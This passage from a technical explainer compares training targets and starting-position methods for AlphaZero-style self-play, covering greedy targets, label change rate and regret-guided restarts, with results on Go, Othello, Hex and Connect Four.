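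The six-simulation example from the start shows how these targets differ. The true value of the root was 0.05, and the network had wrongly scored the position after move B at 0.80. The average at the root is 0.15, and the average for B, the most visited move, is 0.20. The greedy path goes through B to one of its three replies, which scored 0.10, 0 and -0.10, so the 0.80 score doesn't directly affect the target, though it still sent the path through the wrong move. If the network overrates all the positions below B by 0.90, as it did B, the greedy target is around 0.80 or higher, no better than the others.

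Willemsen and colleagues first used a small grid in which the agent has to move right eight times to earn 0.1. In every state it can also leave through one exit for a reward of 0 or through another for -1. Even a little exploration makes the best policy, always moving right, look worse than leaving at once for 0. If the agent moves right 90% of the time and takes each exit 5% of the time, the last state is worth 0.04 and the one before it -0.014. After 40,000 games, only the program with the greedy target preferred to move right in every state. It had reached the seventh state 540 times, while the program with AlphaZero's target had reached it 14 times.

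In Connect Four and a 6×6 version of the board game Breakthrough, all three search-based targets led to faster learning and stronger play than game results did. Willemsen and colleagues had chosen the exploration settings to suit game results, AlphaZero's original target, so the comparison did not favour the new targets. The three performed about equally well, so the greedy target did not have the clear advantage it had in the grid. However, it was less sensitive than the original target to the amount of randomness in the self-play moves.

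The greedy target removes the effect of exploratory moves, but it relies on a single score, while the other two targets average many. The search reached that score by following moves that looked good, so selection may have inflated it. Willemsen and colleagues leave open whether this winner's curse, another name for the optimizer's curse, affects their target. If the line stops before the game ends, the target is also the network's own estimate rather than a result determined by the rules, so training on it can preserve a mistake that a lost game would have exposed.

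### Starting games from uncertain positions

Self-play normally begins from the opening position, and most of its moves are played in positions the network already handles well. *Go-Exploit*, the method in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), starts some games from positions drawn uniformly at random from an archive of earlier ones. Later methods choose starting positions more carefully.

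In *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2025) look for positions from which a second game could easily end differently. They call the probability of a different result the label change rate. If a player wins from a position with probability q and there are no draws, two independent games from that position have different results with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 for an even position and 0.18 at q = 0.9. The program first estimates this rate from the search value and updates the estimate as more results come in. It then starts new games from the most uncertain positions.

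The new games begin with a move that the search ranked just below its first choice. Cheng and colleagues found that when a deeper search picked a different best move, that move had been among the top three runners-up in 79% of cases. The program also combines the results of the branches into one value label. For an even position, a single result has a standard deviation of 1 on the scale from -1 to 1, while the average of ten independent results has a standard deviation of 0.32. Ten variations per game worked best, improving sample efficiency by 58.5% early in training on 9×9 Go and by 47.3% late in training on the full board.

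The averaging reduces random error in the labels but doesn't correct a mistake that both players make in every branch. The estimated label change rates were very accurate, with a typical error of 0.02, but that accuracy is relative to the program's own games, not to perfect play.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart from positions where the program was most wrong about the result. They define the regret of a position as the average of

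(V − z)²

from that position to the end of the game, where V is the search's value for the move it played and z is the result. A confident mistake, with V = 0.9 and a loss, contributes 3.61. A position scored at 0 contributes 1 whoever wins, even if the two sides really do have equal chances, so regret also picks up positions that are merely balanced.

The program keeps 100 high-regret positions and starts half its games from them. It chooses a position with a regret of 0.8 about a thousand times as often as one with 0.4. An extra output of the network ranks positions by expected regret, so the program can also pick positions that the search examined but that never occurred in a game.

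After the same amount of training data, networks trained with regret-guided restarts were stronger than ordinary AlphaZero by 76 Elo points in 9×9 Go, 70 in 10×10 Othello and 84 in 11×11 Hex. With the small networks in this test, each round of training took about 25% longer. Tsai and colleagues also continued training a larger 9×9 Go network that already won 69.3% of its games against KataGo. Its win rate rose to 78.2% with regret-guided restarts, but only to 70.2% with normal training, and it stayed at 69.2% with uniform restarts. Go-Exploit had helped early in training from scratch, when the network could learn from almost any position. Once mistakes are rare, the network usually already evaluates a random position well, so training on it adds little.

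The average regret of the stored Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the buffer to 0.296 when they left. Tsai and colleagues take this as evidence that the program corrected its mistakes, but the higher win rate is better evidence, because some of the fall would have happened without any learning. Many positions entered the buffer after one unusually surprising game, and a replay will tend to be less surprising.

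Like the symmetry-based training tested on small solved games, these methods can correct a shared error because they change what the network learns about a whole class of positions. But they can only detect errors that show up in games the program plays against itself. If both sides misjudge a ring of stones in the same way, the result agrees with the estimated value and the regret is close to zero. The label change rate is also low, about 2% for a position with an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo's developer had to add positions from the attacks to the training data to address the errors with circular groups.
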